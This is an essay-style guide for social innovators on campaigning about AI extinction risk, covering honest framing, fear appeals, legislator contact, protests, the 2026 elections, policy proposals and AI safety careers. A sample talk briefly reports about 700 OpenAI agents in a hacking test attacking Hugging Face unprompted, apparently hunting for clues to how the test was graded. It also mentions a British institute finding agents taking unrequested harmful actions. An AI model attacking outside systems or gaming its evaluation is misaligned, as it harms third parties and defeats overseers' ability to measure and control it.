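Critics suspect AI companies of using warnings about existential risk as advertising, because a product that might end the world sounds impressive. The industry's history gives this suspicion some support. Transformer reports that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which warned about the danger, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. Daniel Filan, a METR researcher, says it would look odd if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

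But many people who give these warnings are trying to obstruct the companies. In March 2026 campaigners protested outside Anthropic's office against the AI race. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and venture capitalists, has reported raising over $75 million. Trippenbach and colleagues say that such funds aim to elect legislators who will avoid regulating AI. This funding counts against the idea that the industry as a whole spreads fear to win rules that shut out new competitors. An individual company could still benefit from the publicity while fighting the rules, so it helps to ask whether an executive who warns of disaster also supports measures that would cost the company money.

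The charge about donors is partly true. Effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to decide how to do the most good, supplied much of the early money and talent for AI safety research, and many leading figures share donors. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks outsiders find it hard to trust the field's stated motives because its emphasis on fundraising and private deals looks like a search for power. The investor Marc Andreessen goes further and calls the field's public campaigns "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money".

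Funding can explain why certain organisations exist and what they study, but it doesn't explain why about a quarter of American voters think extinction is likely, or show whether they are right. A social innovator who takes money from a funder with a strong position on AI should disclose it before critics raise it.

### Is it honest to start with jobs or children?

John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns about the risk of human extinction from AI, told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination." He wants campaigners to approach people through their worries about children or data centres. A speaker can honestly start with a problem she also cares about, but it becomes dishonest if she lets people believe that problem is her main reason for being there.

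If a parent gave £50 to a campaign for safer chatbots, and the campaign spent £45 of it lobbying for limits on superintelligence, she could fairly say that she had been misled. But if its leaflet had said that superintelligence was the campaigners' biggest worry, and that the tests they wanted would also cover chatbots used by children, she could have decided for herself whether to donate.

Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, gives a more principled reason for linking the issues. He thinks lost jobs, surveillance and extinction risk all stem from a few investors and executives having too much power and answering to nobody. Someone who believes this can honestly argue it, but anyone who thinks superintelligence would be just as deadly under fair and democratic ownership would need a different reason.

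More questionably, Trippenbach and colleagues recommend stories such as the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot, which they regard as useful "regardless of how common they may be". They acknowledge that people judge how common an event is by how easily they can recall an example, so such a death may seem more typical than it is. A campaigner can tell a true story about a death, with the family's agreement, but should also say how much is known about how often such deaths occur.

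### Distress and the attack on Sam Altman's home

Fear is unpleasant, which counts against using it in campaigns. In the 71 groups where Tannenbaum and colleagues could check how afraid people felt, frightening messages raised fear by d = 1.00, over three times their average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Very frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones. A speaker who describes in detail how everyone might die is therefore likely to upset people without persuading more of them. It is kinder to tell people beforehand what the talk is about and to stay afterwards for anyone who is upset.

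Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a document with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. According to Transformer, he had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on a public forum run by the campaign group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

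None of this shows why the attack happened. Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a movement that could turn people's anger into political action. It also notes that decades of climate campaigning have led to less violence than one would expect if warnings of catastrophe reliably radicalised people. Both points are speculative and rest on very few cases. Many of those who cheered the attack online seemed to have no connection with AI safety, so campaigns that stir up anger at billionaires may carry risks too.

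Campaigners can choose their words carefully without knowing the cause. In an earlier case, the Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down. Campaigners who say that a few named people are about to kill everyone should expect that some listener may take it as a reason for violence. They should say plainly that violence is wrong and give people something lawful to do.

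### A five-minute introduction for social entrepreneurs

The speaker in this example is invented. She runs an employment charity and is talking to about forty people who run social ventures.

> Two years ago, our funder paid us for every person we placed in a job. Within months, one of our teams was filling one-day warehouse shifts, because a shift counted the same as a permanent job. Nobody meant any harm; they were doing what the funding paid for. I expect some of you have had a target like that.

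She starts with something the audience has experienced, so they can follow the idea of misalignment without technical terms. Anyone who borrows this script should replace the story with a true one.

> AI can go wrong in the same way, and I'll explain how. I worry about what AI will do to jobs, but I worry most that it could one day kill huge numbers of people, possibly all of us. No AI company or campaign group pays me to say this.

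She states her main worry in the first minute so that nobody later feels tricked into listening. A speaker who does receive such money should name the source here.

> In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into software. An agent is an AI that can do things on a computer as well as talk. About 700 of them joined an attack on a real company, Hugging Face. No person had told them to attack it. They seem to have been looking for clues about how OpenAI would mark the test. This was a hacking test with many of the safeguards off, so it isn't a reason to worry about the AI that helps with your grant applications.

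A real event makes the danger easier to imagine. She says "seem to" because investigators had to infer the motive from what the agents wrote. She also mentions that safeguards were missing, because people who found that out later might stop trusting the rest of her talk.

> If far more capable systems ran things we can't do without, like power stations or hospitals, and chased the wrong target, we might notice too late or find that we can't turn them off. Nobody has seen that happen. It's an argument about the future, and some very good scientists think it's wrong. Nobody knows how likely it is. In a survey at the end of 2024, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would wipe us out or leave us permanently powerless. The middle answer was 10%, but a quarter of them said 1% or less, a quarter said 25% or more, and about nine in ten of the people invited didn't answer. I think that's enough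 to take the risk seriously, but anyone who gives you an exact number is guessing.

She separates what has happened from what might happen. She gives the range of answers because "10%" alone would sound like a measurement. She leaves out how people might die, since the extra fear probably wouldn't persuade anyone.

> AI already hurts people, through biased decisions and fake images, and I'm not asking you to care about that any less. Independent testing could help with both. This summer, tests by a British government institute found AI agents taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. By the door there's a letter asking our MP to support independent tests before companies release their most powerful systems. It takes two minutes to read and sign. I can't promise it will change the law, but he'll know that organisations in his area care about this. I'll be here in the break if this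 has upset you, or if you think I'm wrong.

She asks for one signature because frightening messages have worked better for one-off actions than for repeated ones. The British example gives the audience reason to believe that testing works, and the letter by the door makes signing easy. She is careful not to promise that the letter will succeed, though a promise might collect more signatures.

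## Putting pressure on governments and companies

In August 2026, residents of Upper Sandusky, a small city in Ohio, tried to force a vote on banning large data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. They handed in 301 signatures, but officials accepted only 192 of the 212 required by the city's charter. Hours before the deadline, the residents collected enough additional valid signatures to exceed the requirement by 17. In November, more than 76% of voters backed the ban, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*.

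In Upper Sandusky, a signature led to a vote that produced a rule. A law on frontier AI takes many more steps. People who are worried have to say so, others have to organise around a particular demand, and enough legislators have to vote for the same bill.

### Speaking openly

Many people who worry about AI keep quiet because nobody around them mentions it. The careers charity 80,000 Hours argues that people judge which views are sensible by listening to those they trust, so being candid with friends and colleagues can spread concern. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how easily such spread can start or stop. His example was a crowd deciding whether to riot, but his model also applies to people deciding whether to speak.

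Suppose 100 people run social ventures in the same city. All of them are worried about AI, but each will say so publicly only after a certain number of the others have. That number is the person's threshold. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1. Two people have now spoken, so the third does too, and eventually all 100 have spoken.

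If the person who needed to hear from one colleague instead needs to hear from two, the first person speaks and nobody follows, because everybody else is waiting to hear from at least two. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) adds a more extreme case, in which everybody is eager to speak but nobody will go first.

| Thresholds of the 100 people | Average threshold | How many speak |
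|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, and so on to 99 | 49.5 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, and so on to 99 | 49.51 | 1 |
| 1 for everybody | 1 | 0 |

Granovetter writes the rule as r(t+1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of people who have spoken after t rounds and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or less. In both groups, 1% have spoken after the first round. In the first group, 2% have a threshold of 1% or less, so the share who have spoken rises to 2% in the next round. In the second group, only 1% have a threshold that low, so the share stays at 1%.

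The second group is one person away from a full cascade. If either person with a threshold of 2 spoke after hearing one colleague, everybody would eventually join in. The same would happen if anyone else spoke early, even somebody with a threshold of 60, because two people would then have spoken and the rest would follow.

This is a reason to speak up even when nobody seems to respond, but a speaker can't know whether the group is so finely balanced. Granovetter calculates that if groups of 100 formed at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, about half would end with at most one person taking part. A campaign could take off in one city and fail in another just because different people happened to be present.

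The simple model assumes that everybody can see what everybody else does, and that a stranger's example counts as much as a friend's. Granovetter also considers a case in which friends count double. Suppose 48 of 100 people have joined, which isn't enough for somebody with a threshold of 50%. If 15 of that person's 20 friends are among the 48, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. Worried people may therefore have more influence in a group chat of friends than on a public platform.

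People are also less consistent than the model assumes. When Macy and Evtushenko let simulated people sometimes act before reaching their threshold or hold back after reaching it, cascades became more predictable, and some began even though nobody was always willing to go first. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) criticises cascade models of the Arab Spring uprisings for neglecting identity and institutions. For example, a professional body can get hundreds of members to speak at once, or an employer can keep them quiet.

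80,000 Hours believes that a cascade of concern about AI is already under way. Polls from 2026 mostly show smaller changes than a cascade would suggest, and nobody has measured how many others people need to hear speaking up about AI before they do so themselves. Even a complete cascade would only produce 100 people who have said they are worried, and someone with power would still have to hear them.

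### Contacting a representative

According to 80,000 Hours, over 90% of US congressional staff surveyed said that a visit or personal email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member. Few staff would want to admit that their office ignores voters, so these answers probably overstate the effect.

Experiments on how legislators vote are better evidence. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) reports one on a 2011 Michigan bill to make schools adopt policies against bullying. The researchers randomly chose which legislators would get calls about the bill. A consulting firm phoned voters, read them a short description of the bill and connected those who agreed directly to their legislator. The researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls to each chosen legislator. Legislators chosen for calls were about 12 percentage points more likely than the others to vote for the bill.

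Extra calls made no detectable difference. Bergan (2015) suggests that state legislators hear from the public so rarely on most subjects that a handful of calls may be enough. An earlier New Hampshire experiment with a few emails to each legislator produced a larger change, of about 20 points.

These are two bills in two state legislatures. The bullying bill received little press coverage, and the parties' positions on it weren't clear. Bergan expects constituents to have less influence on well-publicised, polarising issues, and AI became much more prominent in 2026. Congressional offices also get a lot of mail, with a typical member receiving 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week according to *Legislative Correspondence Management Practices* (Abernathy, 2015).

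A few changed votes matter only when the result is close. Suppose a bill needs 51 votes in a chamber of 100, and campaigners get constituents to call 25 of the members. If the calls had as large an effect as in Michigan, they would gain about three votes. That would pass a bill with 48 supporters, but make no difference to one with 40 or one that never came to a vote.

80,000 Hours advises people to give their address, explain their worry in their own words, make one specific request and ask for a reply. Form letters may count for much less, as it says, but the Michigan callers also got their message from a script, so a short, standard request still has some value. A charity director with little time could ask supporters to sign a prepared letter and encourage a few of them to visit their representative. Bergan's *Contacting your legislator* recommends citing good evidence, because politicians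 may discount an opinion they disagree with.

### Joining a campaign

A campaign group can do things that one letter writer can't. It can find out when a bill is due for a vote and which legislators are undecided, then ask those legislators' constituents to call them in the same week. Its members also don't each have to become experts on the bill.

ControlAI, the British non-profit that pays video creators, also briefs politicians on the risk and asks them to support binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that more than 100 British parliamentarians had done so. This suggests that politicians no longer consider the subject too strange to take a public position on. But the British government controls most of Parliament's timetable, so supporters on the back benches and in the House of Lords can rarely pass a law that ministers don't want.

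ControlAI's work with creators reaches far more people. One paid video had 1.6 million views. If every view came from a different British voter and one in a thousand wrote to their MP, that would be 1,600 letters, or two or three for each of the 650 constituencies. Judging by New Hampshire, even that few would be worth having. But view counts don't show how many people wrote, and many viewers probably live outside Britain.

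Campaigns also fail when they can't attract people outside their own circle. Transformer describes a survey from about 2024 in which 17 prominent AI safety experts said the field's main mistakes were arguing too theoretically and being too insular. Alex McCoy of Humans First thinks Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that whichever organised groups take part will shape the result. A broad coalition still needs to agree on what to ask for, since people who dislike AI companies may want anything from lower electricity bills to a worldwide ban.

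### Protesting

Protests against the race to build superintelligence have been small. Transformer estimates that the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them men and nearly all white. It also suggests that asking company heads to pause if everybody else does is too hedged a demand to attract a large crowd, at least for now.

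Protests can affect elections when enough people come. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Madestam, Shoag and colleagues studied the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. They compared places where it rained that day with places where it didn't, because rain keeps people at home but doesn't otherwise change their politics. Where it stayed dry, the local movement became stronger, Republicans won more votes the next year, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each additional protester led to well over one additional Republican vote.

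Protesters' tactics matter as well as their numbers. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. Violent protests probably moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968. Nonviolent protests could still be disruptive, and they influenced press coverage most when the police or vigilantes attacked the protesters.

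Disruption can also reduce sympathy for a movement. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people were less supportive of movements that used extreme tactics, such as blocking a motorway. But a disruptive group may help a more moderate one. After the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London in 2022, people who had become more aware of the group also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, according to *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024). That study had no comparison group, so something else may have caused the change.

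None of this research concerned AI, but it gives campaigners good reason to avoid violence, apart from violence being wrong, and some reason to attract more people before trying more disruptive tactics. A protest also needs somebody nearby who can grant its demand. For example, a company head can agree to an audit but can't make every competitor pause.

### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters in another exit poll.

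Voters can call many things a major factor, as about nine in ten did with government corruption in the same poll. When CBS News (2026) asked for their single most important issue, they put the economy first and the state of democracy second. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, cites an October poll in which less than 1% considered AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. AI may have influenced many voters a little, but it decided few votes on its own.

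Two networks of political funds tried to influence the result. They mostly used super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The spending and results in the table come from NDTV Profit.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Stricter rules for AI | Light national rules that override state laws |
| Backers | Dario Amodei, Anthropic and others | Greg Brockman of OpenAI, investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and others |
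| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates who won | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%), with two races undecided |

Spending totals depend on what is counted. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that found $79 million of AI super PAC spending across 68 congressional races. Public First's supporters also have commercial interests. Half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, part of the Public First network, came from Anthropic, according to *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026).

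Leading the Future's higher win rate is weak evidence of influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. It should expect 42 wins out of 48 even if its money has no effect. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

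Money can matter more in a primary, where voters choose a party's candidate, than in a general election. In a district that nearly always elects a Republican, the Republican primary usually decides who goes to Congress. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that Leading the Future planned to spend $1.5 million on three such primaries. Counting wins in November doesn't show whether the spending worked, because the Republican nominee would probably have won anyway. A voter in such a district may also have more influence in the primary.

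The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry didn't get an opponent of regulation.

Leading the Future's allies then spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". But Trump was unpopular and Republicans lost in many places, so it is hard to tell how much AI contributed to her defeat.

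Candidates may disappoint their funders even if they win. Leading the Future spent over $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Voters who care about AI may also be disappointed by the candidates they support, so they could ask candidates before the election which specific bill they would back.

Social innovators can do all this as private citizens, but their organisations have less freedom. American charities with 501(c)(3) status may lobby for laws within limits but can't back candidates, and British charities can't support political parties.

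### Local votes on data centres

Campaigners had their clearest victories in local votes. According to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), voters in 10 states considered 41 measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40 of them. Other counts are slightly higher. The only defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of under a thousand people.

Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens, not officials, started over half of the measures. Local campaigners won those votes even though technology companies and their allies may have outspent them by about 100 to 1, according to a campaign group's estimate cited in the article.

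Most of these campaigns weren't about existential risk. Jamil Davis, an organiser in Florida, said people he met on the doorstep almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. Other common complaints were noise, water use and the loss of farmland. Voters in Ohio approved 21 of the measures. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) quotes a professor there who found concern about electricity bills in cities, suburbs and farming areas.

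The measures were also narrower than the word "ban" suggests. Many in the Midwest apply only to sites that use more than 25 megawatts, and some elsewhere last for 180 days. One in Kansas is much stricter, with a 10-year ban on sites that use over 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

Local bans on data centers have done little so far to slow the AI industry. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined 2.3 gigawatts of power, while companies expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. Companies can also build elsewhere, and limits on data center power don't require them to test their models.

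Someone worried about extinction can still learn from these campaigns. The campaigns asked for something a city could legally do, and residents could see how it would affect them. A safety campaigner who joins one should be open that extinction is her main worry.

### Pressure from employees and customers

Companies can change their behaviour without a new law. After the Bores race, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future amid strong objections from OpenAI employees. He had already given the same amount earlier in the year. Skilled AI researchers are expensive to replace and can easily find work at a rival, so employers have good reason to listen to them.

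Few social innovators spend enough to influence a large AI company. A charity that cancels 10 subscriptions will hardly affect its revenue. A purchasing group that represents hundreds of charities might at least get an answer if it asked for evidence of outside testing before signing a contract. The group would have to be willing to choose another supplier, and charities that liked the original product might leave.

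The donation was also about politics rather than safety. Employees might find it harder to get their company to delay a profitable model, because the delay could lower the value of their own shares.

### What campaigners ask for

Audits and incident reports are the most modest demands. An audit law could require companies to let independent testers examine a model and see internal records before release. Companies already promised to use outside auditors in the White House accord, but that promise is voluntary and they can ignore it. A law would still need to specify who chooses the auditor, what the tests cover and whether a bad result stops the release.

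A reporting law would make companies tell a government body about serious incidents, such as an agent breaking into another organisation. Regulators could then warn others and look for patterns. But companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A reporting law would therefore work better if companies also had to monitor their agents.

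State legislatures offer a quicker route to regulation than Congress. California already requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and a similar law in New York takes effect on 1 January 2027. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote state AI laws, won seats in the House in November. They can now press for national versions, but they will need many allies to make much progress.

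The most drastic American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The Standard explains that the bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. The House version generally defines AI as advanced if its training used at least 10^25 calculations, or ten million billion billion. The department's head would adjust that number every year.

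The bill would also ban superintelligence outright. The ban covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields, and AI that could destroy or disempower humanity. People who recklessly broke some of the bill's rules could face up to 20 years in prison.

Both versions went to committees. Sanders plans to revive the proposal when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump has rejected even mandatory licensing of new models, so a ban is very unlikely to become law during his presidency unless he changes his mind.

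The new majority can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's signature. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey promising so many subpoenas that technology executives would need to "plant new forests". Hearings can uncover facts that help a later bill, but they don't force a company to change anything.

Some campaigners also want an international treaty. 80,000 Hours argues that one could work because only a few thousand people know how to pursue superintelligence, and the necessary chips come from a handful of factories and are kept in enormous buildings at known sites. Inspectors could in principle count the chips and check what they were being used for. This would be harder if companies spread their work over many smaller sites, and Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for smaller sites.

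### Competitiveness, China and definitions

Opponents say that strict rules would hold back American companies while foreign rivals continued. The Cato Institute also warns that blocking data centres could leave smaller firms short of computing power. It cites Google's announced $15 billion expansion in Malaysia as a sign that communities may lose the economic benefits.

These objections apply much more to a ban than to an audit. Companies already test their own models, and letting outsiders test them too would add little to the cost of development. A company that paused for a long time could lose its lead. If only the United States paused, a developer that American regulators couldn't control might build the same dangerous system a little later.

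80,000 Hours replies that a government convinced of the danger could persuade China to slow down too. It could share technical evidence of the risk, offer concessions on trade or chips, or threaten to race if China refused. The charity suggests that, as a last resort, American cyber operatives could sabotage Chinese projects, but this could start the kind of conflict a treaty is meant to prevent. Persuasion is more promising if both governments come to see the race as dangerous to themselves, but so far they have agreed on little beyond talks, an incident channel and human control of major military decisions.

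Definitions are a more practical problem. "Surpasses human cognitive abilities" could mean surpassing an average adult or the best expert in each field, and AI might meet the first standard years before the second. A regulator would also have to judge in advance whether a system could disempower humanity.

The limit on computing power is easier to check, but it goes out of date. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years a developer could use an eighth as many calculations to match a model that had needed 10^25, staying well below the original limit. The annual adjustment is meant to deal with this, but officials would have to keep up. The pause would also stop developers from modifying or fine-tuning the systems it covers, so the final wording would need to let them correct dangerous faults.

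Sanders accepts that experts' fears might be misplaced but thinks the government should act in case they aren't. A less permanent option is to raise limits on AI's abilities gradually as safety methods improve, which TechRadar notes OpenAI has described. A law could similarly allow each increase only after an independent test, though people who think no test can reveal a system's real goals would still object.

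Leading the Future argues that companies need one national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws. The Cato Institute adds that a California or New York law can in effect regulate the whole country. A single good law would be simpler for everyone, but a weak one that overrode state laws would leave people with less protection than they have now. Bills in Congress are generally easier to block than to pass, which helps the industry stop a national safety law but also helps safety campaigners stop Congress from overriding the states.

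### Acting outside the United States

People outside the United States can't vote for Congress, which oversees most of the leading AI companies, but their own governments have some influence over these companies. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. People in the EU can ask their representatives whether regulators have enough staff to enforce these rules, which is a smaller request than asking for a new law.

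British MPs usually vote with their party, so the experiments in American states may be a poor guide to what a letter to an MP can achieve. An MP can still pass the letter to a minister or ask a question in Parliament. 80,000 Hours suggests going to a constituency surgery, where an MP meets local people in person.

Some smaller countries have unusual leverage. The Dutch company ASML makes machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, so Dutch export policy affects AI development everywhere. A country that hosts data centres could require incident reports as a condition of permitting them, although a company might move to a neighbouring country with looser requirements.

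80,000 Hours also suggests that a middle-sized country could declare AI companies' attempts at recursive self-improvement a national emergency, which might make it easier for other governments to do the same. This resembles Granovetter's model, with governments in place of individuals. The first declaration might set off a cascade, or the other governments might all wait for a second country to act before they do.

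## Using existing skills and building organisations

A campaign for an AI audit law needs people to draft the bill, explain it to journalists and run the payroll. None of them has to know how to train a neural network. But they reduce existential risk only if their work changes what a company, a government or a technical specialist does.

### What each job can change

| Work | What it can change | Where the link to existential risk may break |
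|---|---|---|
| Policy and law | The wording of a rule, or how well officials enforce it | The rule may never pass, or may cover the wrong danger |
| Operations | How quickly a team can hire, organise and grow | The team's own work may achieve little |
| Journalism and film | What voters and politicians know | The audience may worry and do nothing |
| Community organising | How many people ask for the same thing at once | The group may win something unrelated to frontier AI |
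| Teaching | Who understands the risk well enough to work on it | Students may have learned it anyway, or may go on to build more powerful AI |
| Recruitment | Who gets a job, and how long it stays empty | The second-choice candidate may have done just as well |
| Legal support for whistleblowers | Whether an employee reports a danger, and to whom | Nobody with power may act on the report |

Operations staff handle work such as hiring, contracts, budgets and events. 80,000 Hours knows of an AI safety non-profit that planned to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. Suppose a similar organisation would reach 80 staff with an excellent head of operations, 75 with its second-choice candidate and 60 if it left the job empty. The excellent head of operations adds 20 staff if nobody else suitable would have taken the job, but only five if the second-choice candidate would have. How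 much good this does depends on the work the extra staff do.

In policy jobs, knowing how government works can be as useful as knowing about AI. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) reviewed three years of published material on what employers in the field need. Her list for policy includes knowing which agency does what, working with people who disagree, and explaining technical problems in short memos. People learn much of this on the job. Yvette Bourcicot, a lawyer, led teams that wrote personnel policy for 1.4 million US Army soldiers and civilians before she became a fellow at IAPS, an AI policy think tank (IAPS, *2026 AI Policy Fellows*). Her background is in government and law rather than computer science, though few newcomers have a record like hers.

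Recruiters can find people whom employers would otherwise miss. 80,000 Hours searches for candidates to fill jobs at other organisations, and says that roughly half the people who eventually got those jobs had never been in its database. Somebody who knows hundreds of charity managers or teachers could help find such candidates.

### A shortage of staff and hundreds of applicants

In two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grant-making organisation, AI safety employers said that senior management and operations jobs were the hardest to fill. 80,000 Hours also argued in *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) that people neglect these jobs because supporting others seems less exciting than working on the problem directly. The charity advises people on careers and recruits for the field, so it has an interest in this, but Zurek also found senior operations staff scarce. She warns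 that her evidence comes mostly from a few organisations that publish a lot, and that she had been in the field for only four months.

Newcomers still find it hard to get hired. Zurek has heard that many of these jobs attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Employers want people who have both managed teams and thought hard about AI risk. Someone with 15 years of management experience may get a vague rejection because her answers didn't show she understood the organisation's priorities. Accountants and employment lawyers usually need to know less about AI risk than people who run programmes or decide whom to train.

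Employers may also be overlooking people with relevant experience. Zurek wrote that almost no groups of candidates outside AI safety had experience of building a field, apart from organisers in the effective altruism movement. When one reader questioned this, Zurek accepted that such people exist but said employers had no obvious way to find them. Another reader objected that environmental, labour and health movements had been building fields for decades, and that the Sierra Club alone had chapters in every American state and around four million members. This objection seems right and encouraging for social innovators, though they would still have to persuade employers that their experience counts.

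The pay can be high by charity standards. In April 2026, *Open position* (2026) offered $125,000–145,000 for an operations job with 80,000 Hours' video team in San Francisco. That summer the charity advertised recruitment jobs in London at £93,000–109,000 and £112,000–130,000. These are salaries at one organisation in two expensive cities, so they are little guide to what a small campaign group can afford. 80,000 Hours tells people from business to expect a pay cut for a few years.

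### Courses, fellowships and volunteering

A short course is a low-commitment way to find out whether the subject suits someone. GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, ran a free American course from September to December 2026 that took five hours a week, about 60 hours in all. It held the live sessions after working hours so that people could keep their jobs.

Fellowships take more time but usually pay. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* is for people who want to do something other than traditional research. Past fellows have organised events, managed a policy project and planned an AI safety organisation's publicity. MATS, which mainly trains researchers, added a track in autumn 2026 for people who want to found organisations or build the field. MATS offered $5,000 a month for 10 weeks, plus housing, meals and travel.

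The Horizon Fellowship pays for one or two years of full-time policy work in American government offices, Congress or think tanks, according to Rutgers. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, provide references and do a short paid work test. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) says that nearly all fellows find a host organisation. This excludes the applicants Horizon rejected, so it doesn't show how likely a new applicant is to get a job. Some government jobs require citizenship or a security clearance, and most American policy work is in Washington.

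Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship, accepts about 3% of applicants and says that similar programmes accept 1–5%. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of ten programmes would have about a 26% chance of getting into at least one. At ten hours per application, applying to all ten would take 100 hours. The real chance is probably lower than 26%, because a weakness that leads one programme to reject them will often lead others to do the same.

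Programmes mostly measure their results by what participants do afterwards. Zurek reports that 80% of people who attended MATS before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded an organisation in the field. Pivotal's 129 alumni include people who joined the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, and a few founders. Pivotal also reports a quality rating of 8.8 out of 10 from its fellows, but notes that satisfaction is not the same as research impact.

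A programme that chooses the best 3 applicants in 100 should expect them to do well even if it teaches them nothing. It could estimate its own effect better by also following the people it nearly accepted. If 80% of its fellows and 70% of those who narrowly missed out were working on AI safety two years later, the programme could claim credit for a difference of about 10 percentage points. This comparison would not show whether their work made a catastrophe less likely.

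Zurek thinks people in non-research jobs are most likely to get into the field through personal connections. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* describes one such career change, by the former head of a school in Abu Dhabi. After ten years at the school and some evaluation work in London, the writer took about a year to find a full-time job in AI safety. Readers hear less often from people who tried for a year and gave up.

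Volunteering can help people make connections and gives employers work to judge. A charity manager could offer to write a hiring plan for a small AI safety group before deciding whether to leave her job. She should agree on an end date, because a group that gets useful work for free may have little reason to start paying for it.

### Founding an organisation

Social innovators already know how to find an unmet need, test a small version of a solution, bring allies together and get institutions to change. However, Zurek found no solid evidence that AI safety has a shortage of founders. She guesses that at most a few dozen organisations start each year and that perhaps only a few make much difference. Programmes that support new founders also tend to look for the kind of credibility people get from a research career.

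John Sherman, the former television producer, started without that credibility. He knew nothing about AI until he read a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in Time. He now runs GuardRail Now, a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the general public, and is president of the AI Risk Network. He wants ordinary people to talk about AI in their own communities, because he thinks they will be more convincing there than strangers who use specialist vocabulary. Transformer describes his strategy but doesn't report any measurement of its effect on what audiences do.

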